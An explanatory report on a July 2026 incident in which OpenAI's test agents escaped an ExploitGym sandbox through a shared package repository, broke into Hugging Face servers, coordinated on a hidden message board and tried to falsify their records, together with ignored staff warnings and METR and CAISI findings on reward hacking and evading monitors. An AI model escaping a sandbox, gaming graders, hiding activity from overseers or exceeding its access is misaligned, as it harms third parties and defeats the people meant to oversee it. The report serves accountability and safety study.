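# Security warnings to OpenAI and the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

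## The July 2026 attack and the report of ignored warnings

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody at OpenAI had told the models to do this. On 29 September, Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman reported in The New York Times that OpenAI had ignored or dismissed security warnings from people inside and outside the company. The Straits Times ran part of the article and Business Standard ran more of it, both under the title *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

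Months before the attack, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives because they thought the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Independent security researchers also told the newspaper about bugs that exposed staff messages, source code and customers' chats, and said OpenAI had at first disregarded their reports.

The Times report also covered two subjects that are easy to confuse. One is model testing, meaning how OpenAI confines and watches a model while measuring what it can do. The other is corporate infrastructure, meaning the company's own accounts, messaging, code stores and login systems. The July attack started in the test environment, and a leaky test environment is a different fault from a weak login page. The Times presented both subjects as part of a pattern of not putting security first, which may be a fair description of the company.

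*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a detailed Chinese retelling of the article, includes OpenAI's reply. Spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company took every security report seriously, had internal channels for raising concerns and acted promptly on flaws that outsiders reported, but conceded that it needed to improve faster.

### How OpenAI tests for hacking ability

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. In the July evaluations the models worked as agents, meaning that each carried out a task by typing commands, running programs and reading the results, with no person approving the steps. The test was ExploitGym, which researchers had described in a paper of 11 May 2026, according to the blogger Simon Willison. In each task, the agent is given software with a known weakness and must use that weakness to break in. To prove it has succeeded, the agent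 must retrieve a "flag", a bit of data from inside the target.

Software that is practising break-ins needs to run in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment meant to keep whatever runs inside it away from other systems and from the internet. OpenAI's sandboxes were virtual computers in the cloud, and the ones for ExploitGym had no direct internet connection. The agents still needed ordinary software to work with. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary for general readers, explained that agents could fetch such software from a package repository, an internal store that ran on a product called Artifactory. Many sandboxes shared that store, which could reach the internet to download packages.

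OpenAI had also deliberately switched off some of its usual protections. The models it sells refuse many hacking requests, and separate filters block others. If those protections stay on during a test, a model that could break into a server but refuses to would score the same as one that can't. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, because it uses the result to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. So it ran ExploitGym without the filters and with the models' refusals reduced, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its disclosure of 21 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) also reported this admission.

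The reasoning is fairly sound, since a hacking test measures very little if the model refuses to hack. But with the filters off, safety depended on the sandbox and on monitoring, and the two employees had complained about the monitoring.

### From the escape to the disclosure

OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, gives the fullest chronology. On 8 July, agents reached the public internet through the package repository by exploiting a zero-day, a flaw not yet known to the software's maker. The same day, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart began leaving notes for one another in the repository. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face logins exposed on the internet and posted them in the repository.

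The compromise of Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Agents used the logins and further flaws in Hugging Face's own systems to run commands on 41 of the company's dataset servers, take credentials and download four private code repositories. Most of this was done by a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork and never meant to release. OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.6 Sol, and a version of that model with reduced safeguards played a smaller part. OpenAI later counted four accounts on four other services that agents had entered during the attack.

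Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and made it public on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack that an autonomous AI system carried out from start to finish. The company had found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no sign of tampering with the models it offers the public. It did not know whose AI was responsible. OpenAI did not know either when it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to find out whether the intruder had affected its data.

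OpenAI discovered that its own agents were behind the attack a week after it ended, while responding to a separate problem. By 19 July, agents were attacking OpenAI's own research systems, and a monitoring tool detected odd activity around the package repository that day. Responders began shutting down the ExploitGym runs. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own clean-up. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

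### How many agents took part, and why

OpenAI let in three outside investigators: two from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. About 1,200 of them found and used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Once the attack was under way, over 90% of the agents active on the board quickly joined it, even though they recognised in their written reasoning that it was outside their task and unethical.

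OpenAI first said, on 21 July, that the models had gone to Hugging Face to steal test solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the main aim was to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the weakness they had to use could not produce a break-in. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task without doing the hacking. But they had read the ExploitGym paper, and they assumed from it that the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. They saw Hugging Face as a place to find other runs of the test, which might contain clues about the scoring.

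The assumption was wrong because OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. It would have accepted a flag obtained through the shortcut, so the attack earned the agents no extra points.

OpenAI's own numbers are consistent with this account. None of its models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks mentioned on the message board. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August still treats the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. But in its summary from the same day, OpenAI wrote that many agents kept working on Hugging Face days after they already had the right flag, which makes little sense if they were after answers. The outside investigators' interpretation seems better, since it is based on the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their work, while OpenAI called its own July account preliminary.

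The investigation by Wijk and colleagues had limits. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and used AI tools for much of the reading, though they said the tools were often unreliable. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The investigation did not cover the earlier episodes during training or how OpenAI had investigated the incident. The report is therefore good evidence about the agents but offers almost no evidence about who had warned the company.

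### Which warnings came before the attack

The employees' emails came "months" before the attack, according to the Times, which gave no closer date. In AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), five people recalled that staff had been raising concerns about the company's security practices since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

The outside researchers' reports came after the attack. *Three Hackers Used Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (Wright, 2026) reports that Hacktron, a team of three, got into the accounts of several OpenAI employees on 25 July. 杨 dates Hacktron's report only to July, which leaves open whether it came before or after the attack. The team was looking for flaws under OpenAI's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting them. In September, the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit that works on security and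 privacy, reported a flaw affecting ChatGPT users' chats.

OpenAI's own staff and monitoring tools had also picked up signs of trouble between late May and early July. In order, the private warnings and internal alerts run as follows:

| Date | Who or what raised it | Subject | Relation to the attack | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From before late 2022 | OpenAI staff | Corporate infrastructure | Before | AsiaOne |
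| "Months before" the attack | Two employees, by email | Monitoring of models under test | Before | Business Standard |
| Late May 2026 | An internal OpenAI team | An agent's use of a message board and the internet | Before | OpenAI |
| 27 June 2026 | A monitoring tool | Suspicious network activity from an ExploitGym run | Before | OpenAI |
| 5 July 2026 | Monitoring systems | Takeover of the package repository | Before | OpenAI |
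| **8–13 July 2026** | | **The attack** | | OpenAI |
| Late July 2026 (break-in on 25 July) | Hacktron | Employees' accounts | After | Wright |
| September 2026 | Objective-See Foundation | ChatGPT users' chats | After | 杨 |

Both teams of outside researchers made their reports after the attack had ended and after OpenAI had admitted responsibility for it. Any summary saying that both employees and outside researchers warned OpenAI before the attack therefore needs correcting. The mistake is easy to make because the Times article opens with the emails, then moves to researchers who found bugs "in recent months", all under one headline. The article also mentions researchers in general, so someone else may have reported a problem earlier, but no dated report of that kind has surfaced.

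*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) has an accurate headline with regard to the employees. The post by Freedman that Marcus quotes under it mentions only employees.

The later date means the researchers' complaints can't show that OpenAI had notice of the July attack, but it doesn't excuse the company. The complaints are evidence of how OpenAI handled outside reports in the weeks after it had called the attack an "unprecedented cyber incident", when one would expect it to be paying close attention.

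### How strong the evidence is

The emails are the best evidence that somebody warned executives about testing, because the two employees wrote them before the attack and reporters have seen them. However, Business Standard's copy of the article only paraphrases them, so outsiders cannot judge how specific they were. The claim that OpenAI added no new security measures afterwards comes from what the employees told the newspaper, not from the emails.

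Recollections are weaker evidence. The five people in AsiaOne's article, identified only as familiar with the matter, spoke after the July attack and after an October scandal in which federal agents charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. People looking back after those events will remember the worries that came true more readily than the ones that didn't. The five similar accounts are still some evidence, but they mostly describe broad access to code and documents inside the company, which is very different from agents in a sandbox.

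Published assessments, by contrast, have certain dates and anyone can read them, but they seldom concern one company's set-up. In its disclosure of 21 July, OpenAI cited an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had found models such as GPT-5.6 Sol increasingly able to carry out long, multi-step hacking operations. A reader of that evaluation would have known that such a model was dangerous to let loose, but not that OpenAI's package repository was a way out.

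Hacktron's break-in is evidence, independent of anyone's memory, that the flaw existed on 25 July, and OpenAI paid for the report. The break-in does not show whether anyone at OpenAI knew of the flaw earlier. It also has no direct bearing on the sandboxes, which were separate from the accounts that Hacktron entered.

OpenAI's own logs are the source for the alerts of May to July and for most of the attack's chronology, much of it timed to the minute. OpenAI chose what to publish from them, but it had little reason to invent the embarrassing details, such as its on-call staff's advice on 27 June that there was no need to stop the ExploitGym run.

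The agents tried to falsify the records of their work. Wijk and colleagues found small successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, while OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless those logs differ from the transcripts that the investigators received. This discrepancy probably makes little difference to the dates of the warnings, because the June and July alerts came from monitoring systems and incident responders, not from the agents' transcripts.

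## What OpenAI employees told executives about security

When the two employees emailed top executives about poor monitoring of the newest models, executives told them that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to Business Standard. The employees said no new safeguards followed. They spoke to the Times anonymously because they had no permission to discuss sensitive matters in public.

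### The emails and the executives' answer

Testers monitor a model to catch dangerous behavior and to learn how capable it is, since a score can come from a lucky guess or a shortcut. The Times mentions both aims, but it is unclear whether it means the aims of the tests or of the monitoring. According to 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), a Chinese retelling that is fuller than Business Standard's copy, the employees feared that the monitoring was too weak either to show how advanced the technology was or to keep the models safe.

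The emails closely fit the July attack if the employees feared that nobody would notice a model misbehaving during a test, since OpenAI discovered the attack a week after it had ended. The fit is weaker if they mainly feared that OpenAI was misjudging its models' abilities, because the likely harm would then have been a release with too few safeguards. The employees may well have had both fears.

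According to the Times, the executives' answer was about the schedule. The newspaper does not report that they defended the monitoring itself, though they may have done so elsewhere or thought the existing tools were good enough. OpenAI had some monitoring by late June, when a tool flagged an ExploitGym run.

Two years earlier, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, had taken a different position in public. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reported on a note they posted on X in reply to criticism of the company from Jan Leike, a departing executive. They wrote that they were not sure when they would reach their safety bar for releases, "and it's ok if that pushes out release timelines". The note was about when to release a finished model, while the emails were about testing, so an executive could hold both positions.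 But a promise to delay launches for safety means much less if the safety tests have to keep to the launch schedule.

Staff had complained about hurried tests before. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety testing of its 2024 model GPT-4 Omni into one week. An insider recalled that the company planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. Spokeswoman Lindsey Held denied that OpenAI had cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for staff. A member of the preparedness team, which assesses severe risks, said it had done all the tests on a compressed timetable and was now rethinking its approach. The Financial Times later reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests to stay ahead of rivals, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*.

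Those earlier complaints were about launching a model before anyone knew whether it was safe for the public. The emails seem to be about a newer problem, which is that an agent with a command line and a way onto the internet can do damage during testing. Finishing every test before the launch is therefore no longer enough.

### Other complaints, and who made the decisions

According to 凤凰网, two employees told the Times that staff had spent months raising possible security problems in model testing, including poor monitoring. Reporters also saw messages in which employees asked whether the software OpenAI used to manage everyday security had flaws. Such software often has wide access to a company's machines and accounts, so a flaw in it can let an intruder into many of them at once. The two employees said the company either ignored each problem staff raised or acted too slowly.

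The article's headline mentions only ignoring warnings, which is a more serious failing than acting on them too slowly. These complaints are also harder to date than the emails. The "months" count back from the end of September, less than three months after the attack began, so some of the complaints could have come after it. An employee who asks whether software has flaws has also not necessarily found one.

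Employees said that Brockman and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many of the everyday security decisions, and that Altman was not deeply involved. Neither Business Standard nor 凤凰网 names the executives who answered the emails, so they may not have been Brockman or Stuckey. Stuckey also dealt with Hacktron, and later apologised to the team for a remark about its methods.

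It is unclear how much of this reached the board. In a letter to Altman on 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal asked when the board's Safety and Security Committee had learned of the agents' break-ins and whether the company had rejected any of its recommendations. Blumenthal (2026) also quoted an OpenAI staffer's remark, published in Time magazine, that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". OpenAI's own record of alerts supports this for at least the six weeks before the attack. But the staffer was speaking with hindsight, and the letter does not say that they had warned an executive.

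OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, pointed to the company's internal channels, which doesn't really answer the complaint, since the two employees had already reached top executives and objected to what happened next. In 凤凰网's account of the reply, Pusateri neither disputed the emails nor described anything OpenAI had done about them. The admission that OpenAI needed to improve faster comes close to accepting that it had been slow. Pusateri added that OpenAI had slowed some of its AI development and was tightening security in research and testing, steps that came after the attack.

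The Times also asked people outside OpenAI for their opinions. They judged the company as a whole and added no information about the emails. Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of the security firm Abundant Security, thought OpenAI's security was about what one would expect from a research lab that had grown startlingly fast and cared more about beating competitors than protecting its infrastructure. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who runs the non-profit AI Futures Project, blamed careless training of the models as well as poor security. He thought other AI companies were not much better, and Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed similar escapes from tests.

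### Warnings about stolen secrets

Most of the older warnings from staff were that a spy, a criminal or a disloyal employee would steal OpenAI's research, code or models. The usual defence against theft is to limit who can see what and to look out for unusual access. Stricter limits on who could read OpenAI's code would have done little to protect Hugging Face from OpenAI's agents, just as a perfect sandbox for those agents would not stop a spy from stealing the code.

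By April 2023, a hacker had gotten into an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed upcoming technology and had taken details of how the company designed its AI. The hacker did not reach the systems that held the models' code or users' data, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI never disclosed that hackers cracked its internal messaging system*. OpenAI told its employees and board that April but did not tell the public or the FBI, reasoning that the hacker had taken no user or partner data. It also believed the hacker was one person with no ties to a foreign power. The intrusion became public in July 2024, when The New York Times reported it.

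The intrusion prompted Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical program manager at OpenAI, to send the board a memo. He argued that the company was not doing enough to stop foreign adversaries, such as the intelligence services of countries like China, from stealing its secrets (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024 but said the dismissal had nothing to do with the memo. The Information, a technology news site, reported that he was fired for allegedly leaking information to journalists.

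Aschenbrenner has described the firing in detail, but thezvi points out in *OpenAI #8* that the details are Aschenbrenner's own version. Nobody outside the company can say with confidence why it happened. The memo's existence is much better established, and OpenAI treated the memo as real in its denial. Newspapers reported the memo two years before the July attack, so it can't be a product of hindsight.

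Five people told Reuters, for an investigation published in November 2026 and republished by AsiaOne, that staff had taken security concerns to OpenAI's top leaders and board. Some of those staff came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. They had argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information about OpenAI's technology fairly easily. The investigation relies heavily on the five people's memories, but Aschenbrenner's memo lends it some support by showing that at least one employee did put a warning of this kind to the board.

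The five people gave two main examples. The first was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single store, known as a monorepo, where anyone with access could read the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The second was that the company had kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a code storage service, and Slack, a messaging service. The monorepo was so dense and complicated that it may once have put off thieves, but an AI agent can now search that much material for them.

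OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate stores with strict access controls. It said the monorepo does not contain the model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves and without which a thief could not copy it. One of the five people agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. The two sides mostly agree that the shared store existed but disagree about how much harm someone could do with it. The worry was plausible, since Hacktron's researchers reached the monorepo in under 72 hours in July 2026, starting from a flaw in OpenAI's community forum, as Plumb reported in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (2026). They stopped without reading the code.

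When asked about the complaints, OpenAI spokesperson Elana Widmann told Reuters that the company is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in protecting itself against insiders, criminals and foreign states. She also said that its recent actions showed that its security programme was working. That may be true of 2026, but it does not show what leaders did about complaints from earlier years.

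### The recording device

On 13 October 2026 the US Justice Department announced the charge against the engineer accused of bugging the executives' conference room. SecurityWeek's *Employee Arrested After Listening Device Found in OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports that OpenAI had dismissed the engineer, whom federal agents had arrested the previous Friday. Someone had found the device on 30 September, hidden in toilet paper. Several former employees told Reuters that the news did not surprise them.

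The court papers also allege that the engineer used an internal AI tool to look up documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to find out which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. The engineer was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who was trying to recruit staff for a new AI venture. The alleged searches are closer to the staff's complaints than the device is. If the allegations are true, an insider with foreign contacts used an internal tool to find sensitive information, much as people worried about wide access had feared.

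The charge has not been proven, however, and no one has shown that lax access rules made the bugging possible. An employee with a badge can hide a recorder in a meeting room even at a company that guards its code well. The case has no known connection to the July attack or the monitoring of models.

### Where the two dangers meet

Three people told Reuters that when researchers changed the internal tools OpenAI uses to test its AI systems, the changes did not always go through regular security reviews. This complaint concerns both theft and testing, because a flaw in a testing tool could let an intruder in or an agent out. Radar Digital's *OpenAI: Reuters reveals internal security alerts* (2026) summarises this part of the Reuters investigation and includes OpenAI's response that it now reviews the tools periodically.

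This is the part of the Reuters article closest to the July attack, because the agents escaped through software that served the tests. But Reuters does not report that the three people mentioned the package repository, and the agents got through it using a zero-day in another company's product. A review of changes made by OpenAI's own researchers might have missed such a flaw.

The two sets of warnings also share an explanation, that OpenAI was in a hurry. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even to protect themselves from national adversaries. DePue was talking about the industry's leaders in general, and Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI employee, likewise testified to the US Senate that the incentive to put rapid development first affected the whole industry. The executives' answer to the emails fits this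 explanation, although it is only one reply about one set of tests.

Better protection against theft can make testing harder to check. A company protects its secrets by restricting who sees how its systems work, but outside investigators need that information to judge whether its tests are safe. OpenAI ran into this problem within days of the Times article.

### The firings after the article

On 1 October The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the July attack, and that Korbak had been the technical contact for METR. Korbak said OpenAI gave its reason only verbally, and that the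 reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR. Wang said the stated reason was access to an executive's email, which the company had granted for recruiting and failed to remove when Wang asked. OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct and did not link the firings to METR or to the attack.

No published evidence shows that any of these three people wrote the anonymous emails or was a source for the Times, though all three worked on safety and their joint letter of 8 October urged OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models closely. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, Korbak posted that its written reasoning was becoming harder to monitor and that no good substitute existed, The Stack reported. That post came after the attack and was about a different model.

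The firings help explain why the newspaper's sources wanted to stay anonymous. In their letter, the three wrote that current employees were "afraid to speak". Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, quotes Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research group LawAI, explaining that California protects whistleblowers from dismissal when they go to the government or raise a matter inside their company, but not when they go to the press or to private groups. On that reading, the law might protect the two employees for emailing executives but not for talking to the Times.

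OpenAI has also discouraged former employees from criticising it. In a 2024 letter to Altman, Warren and Trahan, two members of Congress, described contracts under which departing employees could lose all their vested shares if they ever criticised the company. Anonymity is therefore a poor reason to disbelieve the two employees, but it prevents readers from judging how much they knew about the tests. Someone who ran evaluations would be a much better witness on monitoring than someone who had heard about them from colleagues.

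### How specific the emails were

The Times's paraphrase of the emails describes a general weakness in monitoring. It doesn't mention the package repository, agents passing notes to each other or a break-in at another company. The employees may have written about some of these things, since a newspaper may leave out technical detail. But nobody can fairly say that the employees predicted the July attack until someone publishes the emails.

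If "months before" means at least two months, the employees were emailing executives by early May 2026, before the ExploitGym paper of 11 May. The emails may therefore predate OpenAI's use of that test. The message-board alert of late May would also have come too late to prompt them.

The executives' reason for haste, which was to release models on time, doesn't clearly apply to the attack either. The research model that OpenAI blames for most of the attack had no launch date, and GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale. If the emails were about tests that OpenAI ran before releasing Sol, they concerned the model that played the smaller part in the attack. But the employees could also have been describing a habit that affected every test, so it would hardly matter which model was being tested.

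A warning can be useful without naming the victim, because executives who hear that nobody is properly monitoring a test can look into it without knowing what the model will do next. If the two employees are right, OpenAI didn't change anything. It is harder to say whether better monitoring would have stopped the agents in time.

Marcus predicted that the Times headline would be "Exhibit One" in any lawsuit over the attack. A court would need the emails themselves, with their dates and recipients, and the executives' full replies. Investigators may be able to get them. Nolan noted that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI around 1 October in an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving its models.

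## What outside evaluators published about AI testing before July 2026

By the end of June 2026, outside evaluators had reported that AI agents often cheat on hard tasks, sometimes by breaking out of a sandbox, and that ExploitGym might contain tasks nobody could solve. None of them is known to have warned that agents could escape through OpenAI's package repository.

### How models learn to cheat

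Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, an automatic grader scores the result, and training makes whatever led to a high score more likely. But a grader can only check what its designers thought to check. If a shortcut scores as well as doing the task properly, training reinforces the shortcut too, which researchers call reward hacking.

In its August technical report, OpenAI described an agent that had to rebuild a software library without seeing the original. The agent could send inputs to a hidden copy and compare the outputs. It found a flaw that let it write files into the environment holding the hidden copy, accessed the original and pasted it into its answer. The grader rewarded this, so training reinforced the behavior.

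Another agent had to publish a post on a mock social media site and make it show a particular update time, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent found that its browser had full control of the machine and used that to change the time. It also earned a reward, and it had arguably followed its instructions. Developers often want a model to find clever shortcuts, which makes it hard to separate acceptable shortcuts from unacceptable ones during training.

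### Advice from the US government

Reward hacking was an old problem by 2026, and OpenAI had published work on it a decade earlier. In December 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, published *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a study by Hamin and Edelman of how often reward hacking spoiled test results. They searched the records of CAISI's past tests and found fairly little cheating. The highest rate was on a set of hacking tasks called CVE-Bench, where at least 4.8% of the records showed a success that came from cheating. Agents had crashed the target server when the task was to exploit a particular flaw in it. The rates for two other tests were 0.3% or lower, though all of these figures are minimums.

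Other evaluators had seen worse cheating, according to a background page from NIST, the standards agency that CAISI belongs to. Scale AI, a company that tests models, caught models looking up test answers online. When it blocked their access to Hugging Face, where many of the tests were hosted, their performance fell by about 15%. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built impossible versions of common tests, and some leading models cheated on them in most cases.

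Anyone who read that page seven months before the attack could have learned that models cheat on impossible tasks and go to Hugging Face for answers. But Scale AI's models were using their search tools to look things up, which is very different from breaking into Hugging Face's servers.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* advised evaluators to review test records with AI tools and to limit internet access where possible. For its own hacking tests, CAISI decided to let agents install software packages and visit approved websites. OpenAI's agents escaped through the package repository in a similar setup, so an evaluator could have followed this advice and still left the same kind of opening. CAISI was worried about misleading scores. It wrote for evaluators in general and did not discuss agents attacking other companies.

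### ExploitGym's impossible tasks

A more specific caution appeared on 11 May 2026, two months before the attack, in the paper that introduced *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026). The paper listed several reasons why an agent might fail a task, including that the weakness it had to use might not be exploitable, "where success is impossible". The researchers had built the tasks from real bugs, each with an input that triggers the bug. Such an input proves that the program misbehaves, but not that an attacker could use the bug to break in. The researchers did not have a working solution for every task.

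This was a known flaw in the test OpenAI was running in July. Two of the paper's sixteen authors worked at OpenAI, so at least some of the company's staff should have known about it. However, the paper described the flaw as a reason to interpret low scores carefully, not as a danger.

The same paper reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags but used the specified weakness for only 120 of them. Usually an agent had come across a neighbouring flaw that was easier to exploit. More rarely, an agent concluded that the specified weakness was useless and looked for entirely new ways in. The paper rightly described this behaviour as an important sign of capability. It looks more worrying now than it did in May, because OpenAI's agents started in much the same way in July but went on to attack systems outside the test.

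The number of impossible tasks is uncertain. No model had ever solved 198 of the tasks for OpenAI, or 22% of the total. According to the August investigation by Wijk and colleagues, the ExploitGym authors estimated that about 30–40% of the tasks, or roughly 270 to 360, are impossible. The May paper's discussion of limitations gives no number, so the estimate can't count as an earlier warning.

The paper's figure is an estimate of how many tasks an agent cannot solve using the specified weakness. OpenAI's scorer accepted any correct flag, so a model that got in through another flaw would have counted as solving the task. This difference probably explains much of the gap between the two figures. Some of OpenAI's 198 tasks may also be solvable but extremely hard.

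### Why an impossible task leads to cheating

Suppose a grader gives one point for a correct flag and zero for any other result, including getting caught cheating or honestly reporting that the task can't be done. Let *p* be the chance of succeeding by the permitted method and *q* the chance of succeeding by a forbidden one. Following the rules gives an agent the higher expected score whenever *p* is larger than *q*. If the task is impossible by the permitted method, *p* is zero, so even a forbidden method that will almost certainly fail has a higher expected score.

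An agent doesn't have to make this calculation for the incentive to affect its behavior. If forbidden methods sometimes earned points during training and giving up never did, training will have made the model more likely to keep trying things.

Long runs make the problem worse because agents stop once they solve their tasks. In a hypothetical batch of 898 agents, one for each ExploitGym task, 22% start on the 198 unsolved tasks. Once three quarters of the other 700 agents have finished, the agents on those 198 tasks make up 53% of those still running. By then, the remaining agents have also used up the obvious ideas.

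OpenAI's data fit this explanation. The 198 tasks made up 93% of those mentioned on the message board, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one of the other 700. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer, and it had let some of them reason for far longer than its products allow.

Some models stop rather than cheat when a task seems impossible. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro frequently stopped early after deciding that a weakness could not be exploited. Stopping early loses a model some points on tasks it has misjudged, but it is much safer. The research model behind most of the July attack rarely gave up.

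OpenAI had run into the same problem by accident before the ExploitGym paper came out. On 8 May, during training, an agent got a spreadsheet task that required online files it couldn't open. After a long search for a solution, it tried to break into the package repository to reach the internet, but failed.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR, which later helped investigate the attack, published its first Frontier Risk Report on 19 May 2026. The report covered a pilot study that METR ran in February and March with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wanted to know what the newest models could do without being caught or stopped inside the companies that had built them, whereas most risk assessments look at a single model when it goes on sale.

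According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), all four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information, such as how they used AI in their own work. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire. Anthropic let a METR researcher work inside the company, with access to its internal systems, to test the software that monitors its agents. The researcher stayed for three weeks and played an "evil Claude", according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*.

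METR considered whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to act against their developers:

- **Means.** METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. Agents could finish some software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, but they were much weaker at stealth and at anticipating an opponent.
- **Motive.** METR collected incidents from public reports, private disclosures by the companies and its own tests. On hard tasks, agents "routinely" deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the job or appear to have finished it. METR's examples of overstepping include breaking out of a sandbox and using exploits to reach the internet.
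- **Opportunity.** The companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied. The researcher at Anthropic switched off or fooled the monitors with modest effort. Monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also read the researcher's notes, and METR expected models to have the same difficulty because they need to reason in writing on hard tasks.

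METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a "minimal rogue deployment", a set of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not hide a large rogue deployment from an active investigation or keep it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible in the following months.

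Wiblin omitted some of this caution when he introduced an interview about the report, writing that models "now have" the means, motive and opportunity to pursue "their own independent goals". METR had said only that this was plausible, and outside artificial scenarios it knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power.

The July attack only loosely fits the idea of a rogue deployment, because OpenAI had launched the agents and knew they were running, although it did not know what they were doing. The attack fits METR's finding about hard tasks much better, since the agents broke the rules to pass a test. It was also consistent with the limits METR described, because OpenAI began shutting the agents down soon after it started investigating on 19 July. But those limits help only if someone is investigating, and by then the agents had been reaching the internet for eleven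 days.

The report's warning was a general forecast about four companies and did not concern any particular test or target. But OpenAI had taken part in the study, so it almost certainly knew the conclusions.

### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

On 26 June, twelve days before the escape, METR (2026) published the warning that came closest to OpenAI's own tests. METR had tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and caught it cheating more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others, it hid exploits in its early submissions to find out how METR would test the final one.

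Sol cheated so much that METR could not get a reliable score. METR measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete half the time, where length is how long a task takes a person. Sol's result was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. When METR excluded the runs with cheating, it got 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours.

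OpenAI had also told METR about incidents inside the company, including some in which the model had tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. Two weeks later, agents were working together on ways to falsify their records.

OpenAI knew about this assessment, since its legal and communications staff had to approve it before publication. METR said this review had not changed its conclusions, but warned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight. The assessment did not cover the research model behind most of the attack.

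But METR was not raising an alarm, and it found the results reassuring in one respect. OpenAI had noticed the bad behaviour and reported it, which suggested that it would notice worse. METR also praised OpenAI's "extensive monitoring of internal deployments". This is compatible with the complaint about poor monitoring that two employees had emailed to executives, because they were talking about models under test. A company could monitor the agents its staff use every day and still fail to monitor those being evaluated.

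METR also acknowledged that this kind of evaluation could not show whether models were learning to evade the monitors, because that would require much deeper access to OpenAI's systems. On the day METR published its assessment, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator access to OpenAI's package repository. OpenAI did not discover this until 5 July.

### The UK institute's findings

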